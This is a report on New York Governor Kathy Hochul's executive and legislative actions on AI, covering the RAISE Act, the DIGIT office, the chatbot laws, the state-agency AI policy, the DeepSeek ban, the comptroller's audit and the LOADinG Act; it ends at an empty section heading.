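# Governor Hochul's executive actions on AI in New York State government

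## The governor's powers over AI and her yearly proposals

Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, has been governor of New York since August 2021. She directs the state's executive agencies, and since January 2024 she has used that power to set rules for how they use artificial intelligence (AI). She can do this quickly and on her own. She needs a law, passed by both the State Senate and the Assembly, to create a crime, order a chatbot company to redesign its product or spend money that the Legislature has not appropriated. Her yearly agenda includes both kinds of proposal, so it may list a program she can start within weeks alongside a bill that never passes.

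### What she can do alone, and what needs a vote

Agency policy is the governor's least visible instrument. The New York State Office of Information Technology Services (ITS) sets technology policy for state agencies and runs many of their systems. Its authority comes from section 103(10) of the State Technology Law and from Executive Order 117, an older order that Hochul continued in 2021. ITS used that authority to issue its acceptable-use policy for AI in January 2024. Such a policy binds agencies and their staff but not private companies, and a later governor could have ITS withdraw it as easily as Hochul had ITS write it.

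An executive order is a directive from the governor herself, and it too binds executive agencies without a vote. It reaches private business only through powers that statutes already give those agencies, such as the power to grant or withhold permits, but it can still affect business substantially. In July 2026, for example, Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which imposed a year-long moratorium on building large data centers (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

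The state constitution requires the governor to deliver an annual message to the Legislature, known as the State of the State. A book of proposals comes with it, but the proposals have no legal force by themselves. In the 2026 book, Hochul (2026) called them "the first step in defining the Governor's agenda" and left further funding details to the budget. The verbs in a proposal usually show which power it depends on. Hochul "will launch" a pilot in which several agencies use AI to check permit applications for missing content, which she can order herself. She "will advance legislation" on labels for AI-generated content, which needs the Legislature's approval.

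Her strongest hold over the Legislature is the budget. The New York State Division of the Budget's *FY 2027 Executive Budget Briefing Book* (2026) explains that Article VII of the constitution requires the governor to submit one, so she writes the first draft. The courts have also limited how lawmakers may change her spending bills, as a New York State Senate resolution on the 2026 budget concedes. Policy goes in separate "language" bills, which can include an AI rule that has little to do with money. City & State's *Here's what's in the FY 27 New York state budget* (2026) reports that lawmakers finished 57 days late, after going nearly five pay periods without a paycheck, and that Hochul and the legislative leaders had argued over the policy items in secret for months. Negotiators can drop a measure during such talks without a vote.

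Hochul also decides whether to sign or veto bills that lawmakers initiate. In December 2025 she signed a group of bills on AI and social media and vetoed one on health data privacy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025). MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* notes that she can also ask the Legislature to hold a bill back until later in the year, which lets her put off a controversial decision until after a November election.

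The governor can also sign a bill and have it changed afterward through a chapter amendment, so called because New York numbers each year's new laws as chapters. Before she decides on the bill, she and the legislative leaders agree on revisions. She then signs the original, often with a memorandum that records the deal, and the Legislature passes a second bill that makes the agreed changes. The sponsors get a law that includes much of the text the governor wanted. Sponsors who refuse risk a veto, and the Legislature last overrode one in 2006.

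Hochul used this procedure in December 2025 for the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced AI models. She signed it with a memorandum objecting to broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the follow-on bill aligned it with a California law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Assemblyman Ed Ra, a Republican, told Newsday in January 2026 that the final version struck the right balance between protection and innovation, but Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the sponsors, wanted some of the provisions cut during negotiations to return in later legislation. The LOADinG Act, on automated decision-making in state government, has gone through the same procedure twice.

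### The proposals of 2024 and 2025

The largest AI item in Hochul's January 2024 agenda was Empire AI, a consortium of universities and research institutions that shares AI computing. It needed public money, so it had to go through the budget, and the Legislature approved it that spring. The ITS acceptable-use policy, also issued in January 2024, did not need a legislative vote.

Hochul also wanted political campaigns to disclose their use of AI. This required a change in the law, which also passed with the 2024 budget. Campaigns must disclose AI content close to an election, but the rule covers only content they generate themselves, as Hochul conceded in her 2026 book.

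In 2025 she turned to the state workforce and consumers, especially children. She announced AI training for state employees and a new office to give agencies consulting and project support, according to StateScoop's *New York governor unveils Innovation Office, cyber incident reporting mandate, AI training*. These were largely matters for the executive branch.

The consumer measures needed legislation, and Hochul worked with lawmakers to put them into the budget they passed in May 2025. One requires companies that offer AI companions, chatbots that simulate a friend or a romantic partner, to tell users that the companion is not human and to refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a mental health hotline (WSKG, 2025). Discussing the law that November, Hochul told WSHU (2025) that young people who turn to AI for friendship may be at risk of "poor social development and dire outcomes".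 The other measure made it a felony to produce, possess or promote AI-generated sexual abuse material of a child under 17.

Both became law, but the companion rule did not bar children from using AI companions. A teenager can keep talking to one after reading the disclaimer. Assemblyman Keith Brown, a Republican, told Newsday at the time that the bill lacked parental controls and that children and teens "shouldn't have access to it".

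### The proposals of 2026

In her message of January 13, 2026, Hochul went further than the earlier laws, which had required disclosure. She proposed some outright bans, labels on all AI-generated content, and a new office to oversee technology.

The labels were to consist of "provenance data", information attached to an image, video or recording about its origin and how it was made. Hochul compared this to a nutrition label. A week later she put the measure into the executive budget as a Digital Content Provenance Act, a new article of the General Business Law. According to the Business Council of New York State's *FY 2027 One House Budget Summary* (2026), providers of systems that create synthetic content would have had to include the data in anything those systems produced or modified. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Pushes Tags on AI Content, No Political Deepfakes in NY* (2026) reported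 that large platforms such as Meta and X would have had to preserve it. The second duty matters because a label does little good if the site where most people see a video removes it.

For elections, Hochul proposed to close the gap in the 2024 rule. Her bill would have banned deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) of anyone who had not consented, including opposing candidates, in the 90 days before an election. She also wanted to prohibit false information about when and where to vote and who is eligible. Her book cites calls that thousands of New Hampshire residents received in 2024, in which an AI-generated "politician" asked them to skip a primary.

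Both the labels and the campaign ban were dropped during the budget talks. City & State's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026) called this good news for Bruce Blakeman, Hochul's Republican opponent in the 2026 election, who had used AI heavily in his campaign messages and may already have broken the existing law by doing so. Lawmakers took up labeling again in a stand-alone bill, the Stop Deepfakes Act, which would require AI providers to include provenance data and large platforms to show it to their users, according to O'Donnell & Associates' *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026). MultiState listed labeling among the measures lawmakers advanced in June and noted that Hochul had until the end of the year to decide on the session's AI bills.

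In January, Hochul proposed limits on young people's use of AI companions as part of a package called Safe By Design, which also covered privacy settings and messages from strangers. The budget agreement she announced on May 7 kept the proposal on AI companions. According to the Office of Governor Kathy Hochul's *Governor Hochul Announces Agreement on FY 2027 State Budget* (2026), the budget would require "disabling integrated AI chatbots for children", meaning chatbots built into online platforms.

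The Legislature then passed a separate, broader bill on companion chatbots from Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assembly Member Alex Bores. It requires operators to find out whether a user is a minor before offering certain features. It prohibits giving minors features that simulate an emotional relationship, mislead them about whether they are talking to a human, or promote self-harm. The Business Council called the bill's definition of a chatbot overly broad and said it would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential online tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, urged Hochul to sign the bill.

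She did so on October 28, 2026, a few days before the election. Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the law sets out a dozen definitions of unsafe companion features and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The attorney general can sue a developer that violates it, and the penalties could include damages, the destruction of data and the shutdown of the chatbot. The law goes much further than the 2025 disclaimer and addresses most of Brown's complaints.

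### DIGIT and the RAISE Act office

The remaining large proposal of 2026 was the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Hochul described it as a "central, authoritative body for digital safety and technological governance" that would devise new approaches and ensure consistent enforcement. Tech:NYC (2026), an industry group, welcomed the plan on the day of the speech and expected it to give businesses and residents a clear and consistent framework. A month later, National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no details of the office's structure or authority.

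The state had already agreed to create an office that sounded much like DIGIT. The revised RAISE Act provides for one within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The bill text published by the New York State Senate defines the office without naming it, specifying only that it reports to the department's superintendent and carries out the act. Hochul's plan put DIGIT in the same department, as Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026) reported on the morning of her speech.

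By the fall the two had become one office. On September 21, 2026, Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake. He became deputy director, responsible for overseeing the rollout of the RAISE Act. DIGIT opened its registration portal for large AI developers on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Under the New York State Senate text of the law, the department divides the cost of administering it among those developers.

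DIGIT exists and does the work of the office that the RAISE Act requires. The act gives that office a single statute to carry out, but Hochul's January plan covered online safety generally, and National Law Review expected DIGIT to coordinate the state's laws on social media, algorithmic pricing and chatbots as well. There is little sign of that wider role so far. The duties that Spangler and EconoTimes list (registering developers, receiving reports of safety incidents, publishing an annual report) all belong to the RAISE Act, and the October chatbot law lets the attorney general, not DIGIT, take developers to court.

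The federal government opposes all state regulation of this sort. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and set up a task force to challenge state laws that conflict with it. When Hochul introduced Gilman, she called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions". A White House official replied to Spangler that conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation.

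### The toy moratorium and the agenda for 2027

In its June 2026 session, the Legislature passed several AI bills for Hochul to consider besides those on chatbots and labels. They require AI developers to disclose their training data, require news organizations to disclose their use of generative AI, and ban setting individual prices based on customers' personal data. Gonzalez's broader New York AI Act, on ethics and transparency for companies that develop AI, did not pass.

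One of the bills put a five-year moratorium on the sale of children's toys with built-in chatbots while a task force studies how they affect child development. Gounardes, who sponsored it in the Senate, told Newsday in January that the prospect of such toys left him "absolutely, mind-bogglingly terrified". When the Senate passed the bill on June 2, he compared the toys to an episode of *The Twilight Zone* about a living doll, according to the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026).

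Hochul signed the moratorium on November 24, 2026, at an event in New York City. It takes effect 90 days later, which leaves the toys on sale through the holidays (Clark, 2026, *Hochul eyes AI in her 2027 policy agenda*). She had said in September that the state could investigate safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI systems. At the signing, she said that AI regulation would be a key topic of her January 2027 State of the State address and that she was preparing a package of proposals for it.

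## Rules for AI in state agencies and the DeepSeek ban

The acceptable-use policy regulates the state's own use of AI, while most of the measures described so far regulate companies or political campaigns. The NYS Office of Information Technology Services (ITS) published the original version, *Acceptable Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, on January 8, 2024, and revised it in March 2025 and June 2026. Under all three versions, each agency assesses and manages the risks of its own AI systems, and ITS writes the rules and compiles a public list of the systems in use.

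### Which agencies and systems the policy covers

The 2024 text applies to state departments and agencies. It also covers local governments, consultants, vendors and contractors when they use technology that an agency or ITS administers. ITS "strongly encouraged" public authorities and boards to adopt the policy but did not require them to. An agency may write its own policy if it includes every requirement in the ITS policy, and the stricter rule applies where the two conflict.

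The policy defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. The definition covers large language models and computer vision (software that extracts information from images), but not basic calculations or simple "if this, then that" programs.

Most of the duties apply only to systems that could "directly impact the public". A system qualifies if it would control or meaningfully influence the outcome of activities that affect, for example, people's safety or rights. The policy's examples include decisions about individuals in policing, housing, hiring and health care, as well as eligibility for benefits and the running of emergency services. A program that flags benefit applications as possible fraud would almost certainly qualify. AI Pro, the generative assistant that ITS offers state employees, probably would not when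 a clerk uses it to shorten a memo. The agency itself decides whether a system qualifies, "in consultation with ITS", and much of the later criticism of the policy concerns how agencies have made these decisions.

### From approval to the final decision

An agency's leadership must approve any new AI system before the agency adopts it, and the agency's legal and operational executives and ethics officer should take part in the approval. For each system that meets the threshold, the agency then names an Information Owner, who must periodically check that the outputs are still reliable, safe and fair.

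The agency must also assess security, privacy, legal, reputational and "competency" risks, using the method in an existing ITS information security standard. For risks specific to AI, the policy refers agencies to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards. The guide describes what makes an AI system trustworthy, such as reliability, explainability and the management of harmful bias. Agencies "should" adopt its "applicable elements", which gives them wide discretion over how much of the guide to use.

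Staff must make the final decision on anything that affects the public, and the agency must document how the AI system contributed. The policy reads, "Automated final decision systems are not permitted."

The appendix is hard to reconcile with that sentence. It lists a "secured and well tested AI system to automate processes with periodic auditing" as an example of acceptable use. But an employee who checks a sample of past results every few months has not made the final decision in each case. The two passages are compatible if "processes" means only steps that decide nothing about a member of the public, such as blocking suspicious network traffic, which the appendix also allows. However, the appendix does not state that limit, and many agency processes, such as renewing a license, end in a decision about a person. The corresponding example of unacceptable use is an AI system that makes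 decisions without thorough testing "and without review by human". An agency could read this as banning only systems that lack both testing and review.

Agencies should tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot on an agency's website. The rule does not cover people whose applications an AI system scores in the background.

An agency that cannot comply, or that has a business reason to deviate, must ask ITS for an exception. The 2024 text sets no criteria for granting one and no penalty for an agency that ignores the policy.

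### The Labor Department's job-matching tool

The state Department of Labor launched its Virtual Career Center during the COVID-19 pandemic to connect unemployed New Yorkers with jobs. HRD's *New York State boosts AI-powered virtual career center* reports that Eightfold, which sells AI recruiting software, later customized the site so that any of the state's 500,000 businesses could post jobs and contact candidates. It also reports that more than 80,000 job seekers had signed up, while Eightfold's *Using cutting-edge technology to help employers fill key roles* gives more than 800,000. The difference is too large to accept either figure with confidence.

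The tool falls within the policy because it recommends matches between people and jobs, and the policy lists hiring as an example of an activity that affects the public. The policy covers existing systems like this one but requires leadership approval only for new ones. Zou (2026) reported in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, for the news site New York Focus, that the department had completed a risk assessment. The rule that agency staff make the final decision fits the tool poorly, because a private employer decides whom to hire and the software influences which candidates that employer considers.

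On January 20, 2026, two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold in a California court. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* relies mainly on a 1970 federal law that gives people rights over reports that companies compile about them. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold gathered social media profiles, location data and records of online activity without proper disclosure or consent. According to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), they say Eightfold used this material to rate applicants and label them "team player" or "introvert" before any human read their applications.

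Eightfold replied that it does "not scrape social media and the like", as Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* reported. In April it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the law does not cover software that analyzes what applicants provide for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The case has since moved to federal court. Late in the summer, Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) still described the plaintiffs' theory as untested.

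The suit concerns the tools Eightfold sells to large employers. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) names Microsoft and Chevron among the company's customers. The suit does not accuse New York of anything, and the state's version may draw on different data. Still, a job seeker in New York might reasonably ask what information the Career Center uses and how to correct a mistake in it. The 2024 policy mentions giving people control over their data only as an example of a privacy measure an agency might adopt.

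Senator Gonzalez raised the case at a budget hearing in February 2026, asking ITS director Dru Rai how his office managed such risks. "We are there to help, but they are responsible for taking the risk," Rai said of the Labor Department. His statement fairly describes the policy. In June, ITS further reduced its role by deleting a provision that would have required certain agencies, including the Labor Department, to conduct risk assessments with ITS. The Labor Department did not tell Zou whether it had taken extra precautions since the lawsuit or received any direction from ITS.

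### The DeepSeek ban

On February 10, 2025, Hochul banned state employees from downloading the DeepSeek app on devices and networks that ITS manages, rather than leaving the decision to each agency. DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company whose app rose to the top of the app store in January 2025, shortly after the company released its R1 model. Hochul cited the app's "connection to foreign government surveillance and censorship" and the risk that it could harvest user data and steal technology secrets. China requires companies to hand over data when the government requests it, according to The Hill's *DeepSeek banned from NY state government devices*. Days before the ban, security researchers reported that DeepSeek's website contained code that could send login information to China Mobile, a state-owned company barred from operating in the United States.

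Quinlan reports in *New York State government bans Chinese AI app DeepSeek* that Rai called the ban "consistent with" the acceptable-use policy. The connection is loose. The 2024 text names no vendor or country, and its closest provision is an example in the appendix that bars employees from entering confidential information into an AI system that may disclose it to an unauthorized recipient. The ban goes further by keeping DeepSeek off devices altogether.

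Texas had acted first, on January 31, when Governor Greg Abbott banned from state devices a number of Chinese apps, including DeepSeek, the social network RedNote and several stock-trading apps. Virginia issued its ban a day after New York. *Governor Glenn Youngkin Bans DeepSeek AI on State Devices and State-Run Networks* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025) describes an order that forbids employees to "download or use" the app. New York's announcement mentioned only downloading, so it is unclear whether a state employee there may open DeepSeek in a web browser.

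Jim Coyle of Lookout, a cloud security company, doubted that bans of this kind protect much data. He told Government Technology, for its article *Where's DeepSeek Banned?*, that millions of apps communicate with servers in China, and he suspected a political motive in singling out one or two. He wanted governments to block the flow of data out of the country instead. Lookout sells to the public sector and so has an interest in broader controls, but his objection applies more to New York's ban than to Texas's because New York named only one app.

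The ban does not formally apply to the State University of New York, which manages its own devices. But in a memo to campus technology and research officials, SUNY directed its state-operated campuses to prohibit DeepSeek on their systems and strongly recommended that community colleges do the same. It also told campuses to create an exception for legitimate research. A researcher needs written approval from the campus's vice president of research, who confirms the need, and from its chief information security officer, who confirms that access will not endanger the network.

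Campuses have applied the memo differently. SUNY Geneseo's *DeepSeek AI Banned on Campus Devices* (2025) lets the chief information officer decide on research use. Zamer's *DeepSeek AI SUNY & state ban* (2026) reports that the University at Buffalo bars students, faculty and staff from using DeepSeek at all on its devices or networks. That rule is stricter than the governor's.

DeepSeek also lets anyone download its models and run them on their own computers, so an American cloud company can offer a DeepSeek model without sending any data to China. The New York ban, as Hochul announced it, covers the app and does not appear to cover such a model. ITS does not seem to have addressed the question publicly. The federal Department of Energy has been more explicit. Ewart and Nomura (2025) told University of Idaho employees in *DeepSeek Access Restrictions Memo August 2025* that the department's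 research security guidance extends to DeepSeek's downloadable models. Using an American host would largely remove Hochul's concern about harvested data, but it might not remove her concern about censorship, because a model can keep the restrictions from its training wherever it runs.

The ban remains in force, according to Global Trade Alert's *Ban on DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence for government devices and networks* (2025), and New York does not appear to have extended it to other Chinese AI companies. Texas expanded its own restrictions in January 2026, when Governor Abbott added 26 names to the state's prohibited list, including the AI developers Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Updates Texas’ Prohibited Technologies List*, 2026).

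### The Comptroller's audit

On April 3, 2025, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the state's AI governance. Voters elect the comptroller separately from the governor, and he can audit her agencies. The audit covered January 2019 through November 2024, according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*. The policy was in effect for less than a year of that period.

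DiNapoli called central guidance and oversight "inadequate". The policy left agencies to decide what counted as responsible use and devoted two sentences to bias. ITS had no inventory of AI systems, and its officials told the auditors that they learned of a system when an agency asked to buy something or requested help. ITS also had no way to ensure that agencies did their risk assessments, or did them properly, according to a summary on the public-employment law blog NYPPL, *New York State's Comptroller Thomas P. DiNapoli issues the second in a series* (2025).

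The auditors then looked at four agencies. The Office for the Aging gives older people a voice-activated AI companion that starts conversations and remembers what they tell it. The office did not know that the policy covered the device. It relied on the vendor to keep the device's answers accurate and appropriate, although the contract did not require this, and nobody at the office checked. Officials could not tell the auditors whether the vendor was allowed to use the recorded data to build other products. The office shared satisfaction surveys that reported a 95% reduction in loneliness among users in 2023, but such surveys are weak evidence for so large an effect.

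The Department of Corrections and Community Supervision uses AI to monitor prisoners' phone calls. The department did not measure the system's error rate, although a false alarm can expose a prisoner to an unwarranted investigation. The vendor described its methods for reducing bias, but the auditors could not tell whether they worked.

The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had the most developed rules of the four, with a governance committee and internal policies on AI risk. Without consulting ITS, it had also written its own definition of AI and exempted its facial recognition software. The ITS definition expressly includes computer vision. At the Department of Transportation, the auditors could not determine whether the system they had picked used AI. Its vendor said it used AI for other clients but not for New York.

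None of the four agencies had periodically reviewed its AI systems for accuracy and bias, and none had trained employees on those risks. DiNapoli made seven recommendations, including more detailed guidance and training from ITS, governance structures in the agencies, and a joint review by the DMV and ITS of the facial recognition software. ITS replied that it was considering improvements and preparing training materials. The DMV generally disagreed with the findings but agreed with the recommendations, and the other three agencies generally accepted them.

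ITS had already revised the policy in March 2025 in response to the auditors' findings, and had appointed the state's first chief AI officer, Shreya Amin, the same month. In an op-ed in NYPPL's *New York State needs better oversight* (2025), DiNapoli credited the updated policy with requiring agencies to check and document how their systems perform. He also wanted a law requiring regular independent audits, because agencies were still largely checking themselves.

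### The first inventory

The 2024 policy directed ITS to create an inventory but set no publication date. The LOADinG Act set one in section 103-e of the State Technology Law, which took effect in July 2025. ITS must post the list on the state's open data website every December 30, and agencies must submit their entries at least 60 days earlier. ITS may withhold information that would endanger the security of its technology or is exempt under the state's freedom of information law, according to the New York State Senate's *Artificial intelligence (AI) inventory*.

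ITS posted the first inventory on December 30, 2025, listing 19 systems from 13 of the state's roughly 100 agencies. They included the Office for the Aging's companion devices, the Labor Department's Eightfold tool, and Google Translate, which the Department of State uses on forms. NY Open Data's *NYS AI Systems Inventory* (2025) gives the agency, vendor, product, main AI capability, and purpose of each system. It has no field for risk assessments or error rates, so readers cannot tell from it whether anyone has tested a system.

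Zou compared the list with contracts and public announcements and found several gaps:

- The DMV reported two AI tools but left out its facial recognition software, which it has used since 2010 and which DiNapoli had singled out eight months earlier.
- The State Police did not appear at all. State contract records show that they use Dataminr, an AI service that monitors for threats and has drawn criticism for surveilling protesters. The state's homeland security division uses the same service and did report it.
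- The Office of Children and Family Services was missing, although it had publicized a subcontractor's use of AI to monitor and train caseworkers.
- At least seven county social services departments use AI chatbots to handle calls about benefits, and none of the chatbots appeared.

Some of these omissions may be legitimate. The State Police told Zou that they use Dataminr only for notifications and that all their AI systems comply with the policy. ITS excluded "back-office or purely internal AI tools" from the list, and agencies could ask it to withhold a system for privacy or safety reasons. At the February hearing, Rai guessed that such requests explained why the list was "smaller than it should be". But ITS has not disclosed how many systems it withheld, and it warned that it had not independently validated the entries. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether ITS withheld a missing system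 or an agency forgot it or decided not to count it.

Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, blamed the threshold. She told Zou that software that ranks permit applications or flags cases for investigation may seem internal to one agency and public-facing to another. She recommended a clearer definition and guidance for each sector, and pointed to the federal inventory, for which agencies complete a more detailed review in several stages. Gonzalez, who introduced the LOADinG Act in 2023, blamed Hochul for weakening its transparency provisions before signing it. Similarly, California reported that none of its agencies had used high-risk AI in 2025, despite public controversies over several programs.

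The June 2026 revision narrowed the duty to report from "state entities" to "state agencies". ITS did not answer Zou's question about the changes, so it is unclear whether bodies such as the Metropolitan Transportation Authority must report. The inventory omits technology that the state pays for but does not run. The Division of Criminal Justice Services funds local police equipment, including AI-powered license plate readers, and Hochul announced $75 million in new grants under the program in July 2026. The division does not track how recipients use AI, and ITS determined that the division itself had no AI systems to report.

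ITS spokesman Scott Reif defended what he called the state's "extraordinary record" on safe and transparent AI. He said ITS had given agencies more documentation and training to improve the next inventory, but did not say which agencies had to take part. The second inventory is due on December 30, 2026, and ITS had not posted it by early December. Onondaga County, which runs one of the missing chatbots, has said it plans to report this time.

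## AI training and job protection for workers

None of the four agencies in DiNapoli's audit had trained employees on the accuracy and bias of AI systems. In October 2025 Hochul announced a pilot of the training she had promised in that year's State of the State. She has since offered most agencies a generative AI assistant, although a state law bars them from transferring employees' existing duties to AI. Her measures for workers outside government have mostly involved gathering information.

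### The training pilot and AI Pro

Employees in the pilot first took an online course on the basics and ethics of AI from InnovateUS, a training platform for public employees. They then practiced with AI Pro, an assistant that ITS developed using Google's Gemini model. The state planned for 1,000 participants, according to Government Technology's *New York Launches Hands-On AI Pilot for State Employees*, and more than 1,200 took part. They came from eight agencies, including the Department of Labor, the Department of Health and the Division of the Budget. About 41% had never used generative AI, and 87% had no training in it.

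Participants used AI Pro to summarize long reports, draft policy briefs, merge overlapping documents and build data dashboards, according to StateScoop's *New York scales up AI tool, training resources to entire state government*. In a survey afterward, 75% said the tool saved them time, 90% said they understood AI better, and 86% wanted to keep using it. Participants entered more than 170,000 prompts, Government Technology's *After Pilot, NYS Expands Staff AI Training to Over 100,000* reports. That is about 140 per person, or two or three per working day over the planned length of the pilot.

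The survey is good evidence that most participants liked AI Pro and found some use for it, but it is of little help in judging how much the state gained. The published results do not include the number of hours saved, a comparison with colleagues who lacked the tool, or any measure of whether the summaries were accurate. An employee who finished a brief ten minutes early would count among the 75% even if a supervisor then spent twenty minutes correcting it.

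The Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act* describes better evidence from Britain. In a trial with 20,000 civil servants, participants reported saving 26 minutes a day with an AI assistant. A later controlled study in one department confirmed meaningful savings, mostly in searching, summarizing and writing first drafts. New York's employees did much the same work, so they probably saved time too, but nobody has measured how much.

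On April 6, 2026, Hochul extended the program to the whole state workforce of more than 100,000 people. According to the governor's announcement, reprinted in NYPPL's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) education and training now available* (2026), every state worker may take the course, but AI Pro goes only to the 50 or so agencies and other bodies that ITS supports. Each one decides whether to use it, and those that do must complete the training.

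ITS does not appear to have published how many employees have taken the course or used AI Pro since then. Maryland, which also gives its employees Gemini, has reported about 12,500 active users among nearly 43,000 people with access, according to Government Technology.

Tech Policy Press' *State AI rollouts are outrunning their own governance* criticized New York for expanding AI Pro only a year after DiNapoli's audit found the state's guidance inadequate. New York's standard contract clauses bar AI vendors from training their models on state data and let the state demand independent audits, but the article noted that it is unclear whether those clauses apply to Google's agreement with ITS.

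### Four versions of the LOADinG Act

The LOADinG Act limits agencies' use of such tools. When Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblyman Steve Otis introduced it in June 2023, it dealt only with the oversight of automated decisions. Gonzalez added job protections a year later, three days before the Legislature passed the bill.

The act that Hochul signed in December 2024 required "meaningful human review" when state agencies used automated systems for certain functions, and an impact assessment every two years and before any major change. Each assessment had to cover matters such as accuracy, fairness and privacy, and an agency that found discriminatory results had to stop using the system, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. The act also barred agencies from using automated systems to displace employees, cut their hours or pay, or take over their duties, including future duties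 that employees would ordinarily perform.

Hochul and the Legislature then revised the act three times in a year, twice through chapter amendments:

| Signed | Impact assessments and human review | Job protections |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Required of state agencies | Cover state employees, including future duties |
| February 2025 | Repealed | Cover state employees, existing duties only |
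| December 2025 | Assessments restored, with some human review, for all government agencies in the state | Extended to school districts and the state and city universities |
| February 2026 | Repealed again | Extended to counties, cities, towns, villages and community colleges |

The Legislature repealed both sets of rules on assessments and human review before they took effect. State agencies must still follow the acceptable-use policy's ban on automated final decisions, but that policy does not bind counties or school districts that run their own technology.

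The Legislature also narrowed the transparency rules. The February 2025 amendment created the AI inventory and required state agencies to list any software that largely automates decisions on matters such as hiring, pay, discipline or firing, according to the newsletter Byte Back. The December 2025 act would have required every government agency in the state to publish a list of all its automated decision-making tools each year, but two months later the Legislature limited this to employment tools. The New York State Senate's *S. 8831* requires local governments and universities to list theirs only "to the extent feasible".

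Gonzalez has blamed Hochul for weakening the act's transparency provisions, and the successive texts show that they were weakened. But Gonzalez sponsored both bills that made the cuts. The Manhattan Institute notes that the memorandum accompanying the first bill described some of the original provisions as unnecessarily burdensome. Her office presented that bill as "first-of-its-kind legislation" protecting state employees, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez speaks* (2025). She may have accepted the cuts to get Hochul's signature. The negotiations left little public record, so outsiders cannot tell who asked for which changes.

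### The dispute over the job protections

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that the job protections block the most useful kind of automation. AI saves the most labor when an agency moves routine work, such as processing applications, from people to software. The law forbids this even if every employee keeps the same job, hours and pay. The institute also doubts that agencies could automate gradually as people retire, because the ban applies to the work itself. The law does not define terms such as "displacement", and no court has interpreted them, so the institute expects managers to avoid anything doubtful. The Empire Center, another conservative group, called the original act "an early Christmas present" for public employee unions.

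The unions agree that the law protects jobs and see nothing wrong with that. Walker (2026), writing for the Public Employees Federation, reported that its president, Wayne Spence, said people can no longer avoid AI but the union has to "make sure our members are protected" as they adopt it. Senator Gonzalez and Mario Cilento, president of the state AFL-CIO, made a broader case in *LOADinG Act will ensure the state uses AI responsibly*, citing algorithmic bias as well as the possible automation of millions of jobs.

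In a June 2025 memo supporting the expansion, New York State United Teachers (2025) argued that humans should take precedence over automation in decisions that could change the life of someone a public employee serves. This is a better argument for the human-review rules, since repealed, than for the job protections. The job protections help to some extent, because they keep AI from taking over caseworkers' decisions. They would not help in a new program that no employee has run, because the rule on future duties is gone.

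How much the law restricts depends heavily on what counts as AI. The prohibition covers only systems that meet the inventory's definition, those that may "directly impact the public". On a narrow reading, a drafting assistant such as AI Pro is not covered, because the employee remains responsible for the final text and the software makes no decisions. The Manhattan Institute acknowledges this reading but doubts that agencies will rely on it. A benefits letter drafted by AI might "meaningfully influence" what happens to the applicant, and an agency that misjudges this could face a charge before the Public Employment Relations Board, which hears public-sector labor disputes.

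A Nassau County case shows what such a charge might look like. In September 2025 the Civil Service Employees Association complained to the board that the district attorney's office had reduced union members' overtime by automating the entry of case data. The union relied on bargaining law and its contract because the LOADinG Act did not yet cover counties. The Manhattan Institute believes a similar complaint could now also rely on the act. But the text in *S. 8831* prohibits cuts only to "non-overtime" hours, so the union would have to argue instead that the software had taken over employees' duties. The county could reply that data entry is "basic automation", which the definition of AI excludes.

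The evidence so far does not settle the dispute. ITS offered AI Pro across state government while the job protections were in force, so the protections have not completely blocked agencies from adopting AI. But the uses reported from the pilot were mostly summaries, briefs and similar work, and the Manhattan Institute expects agencies to limit AI to peripheral tasks that do not change who does the work. Its researchers found no formal disputes under the law, although complaints often stay private for a year or more until the board decides them. They also named no project that an agency dropped because of the law. The protections expire on July 1, 2028, unless the Legislature renews them.

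### The question about AI in layoff notices

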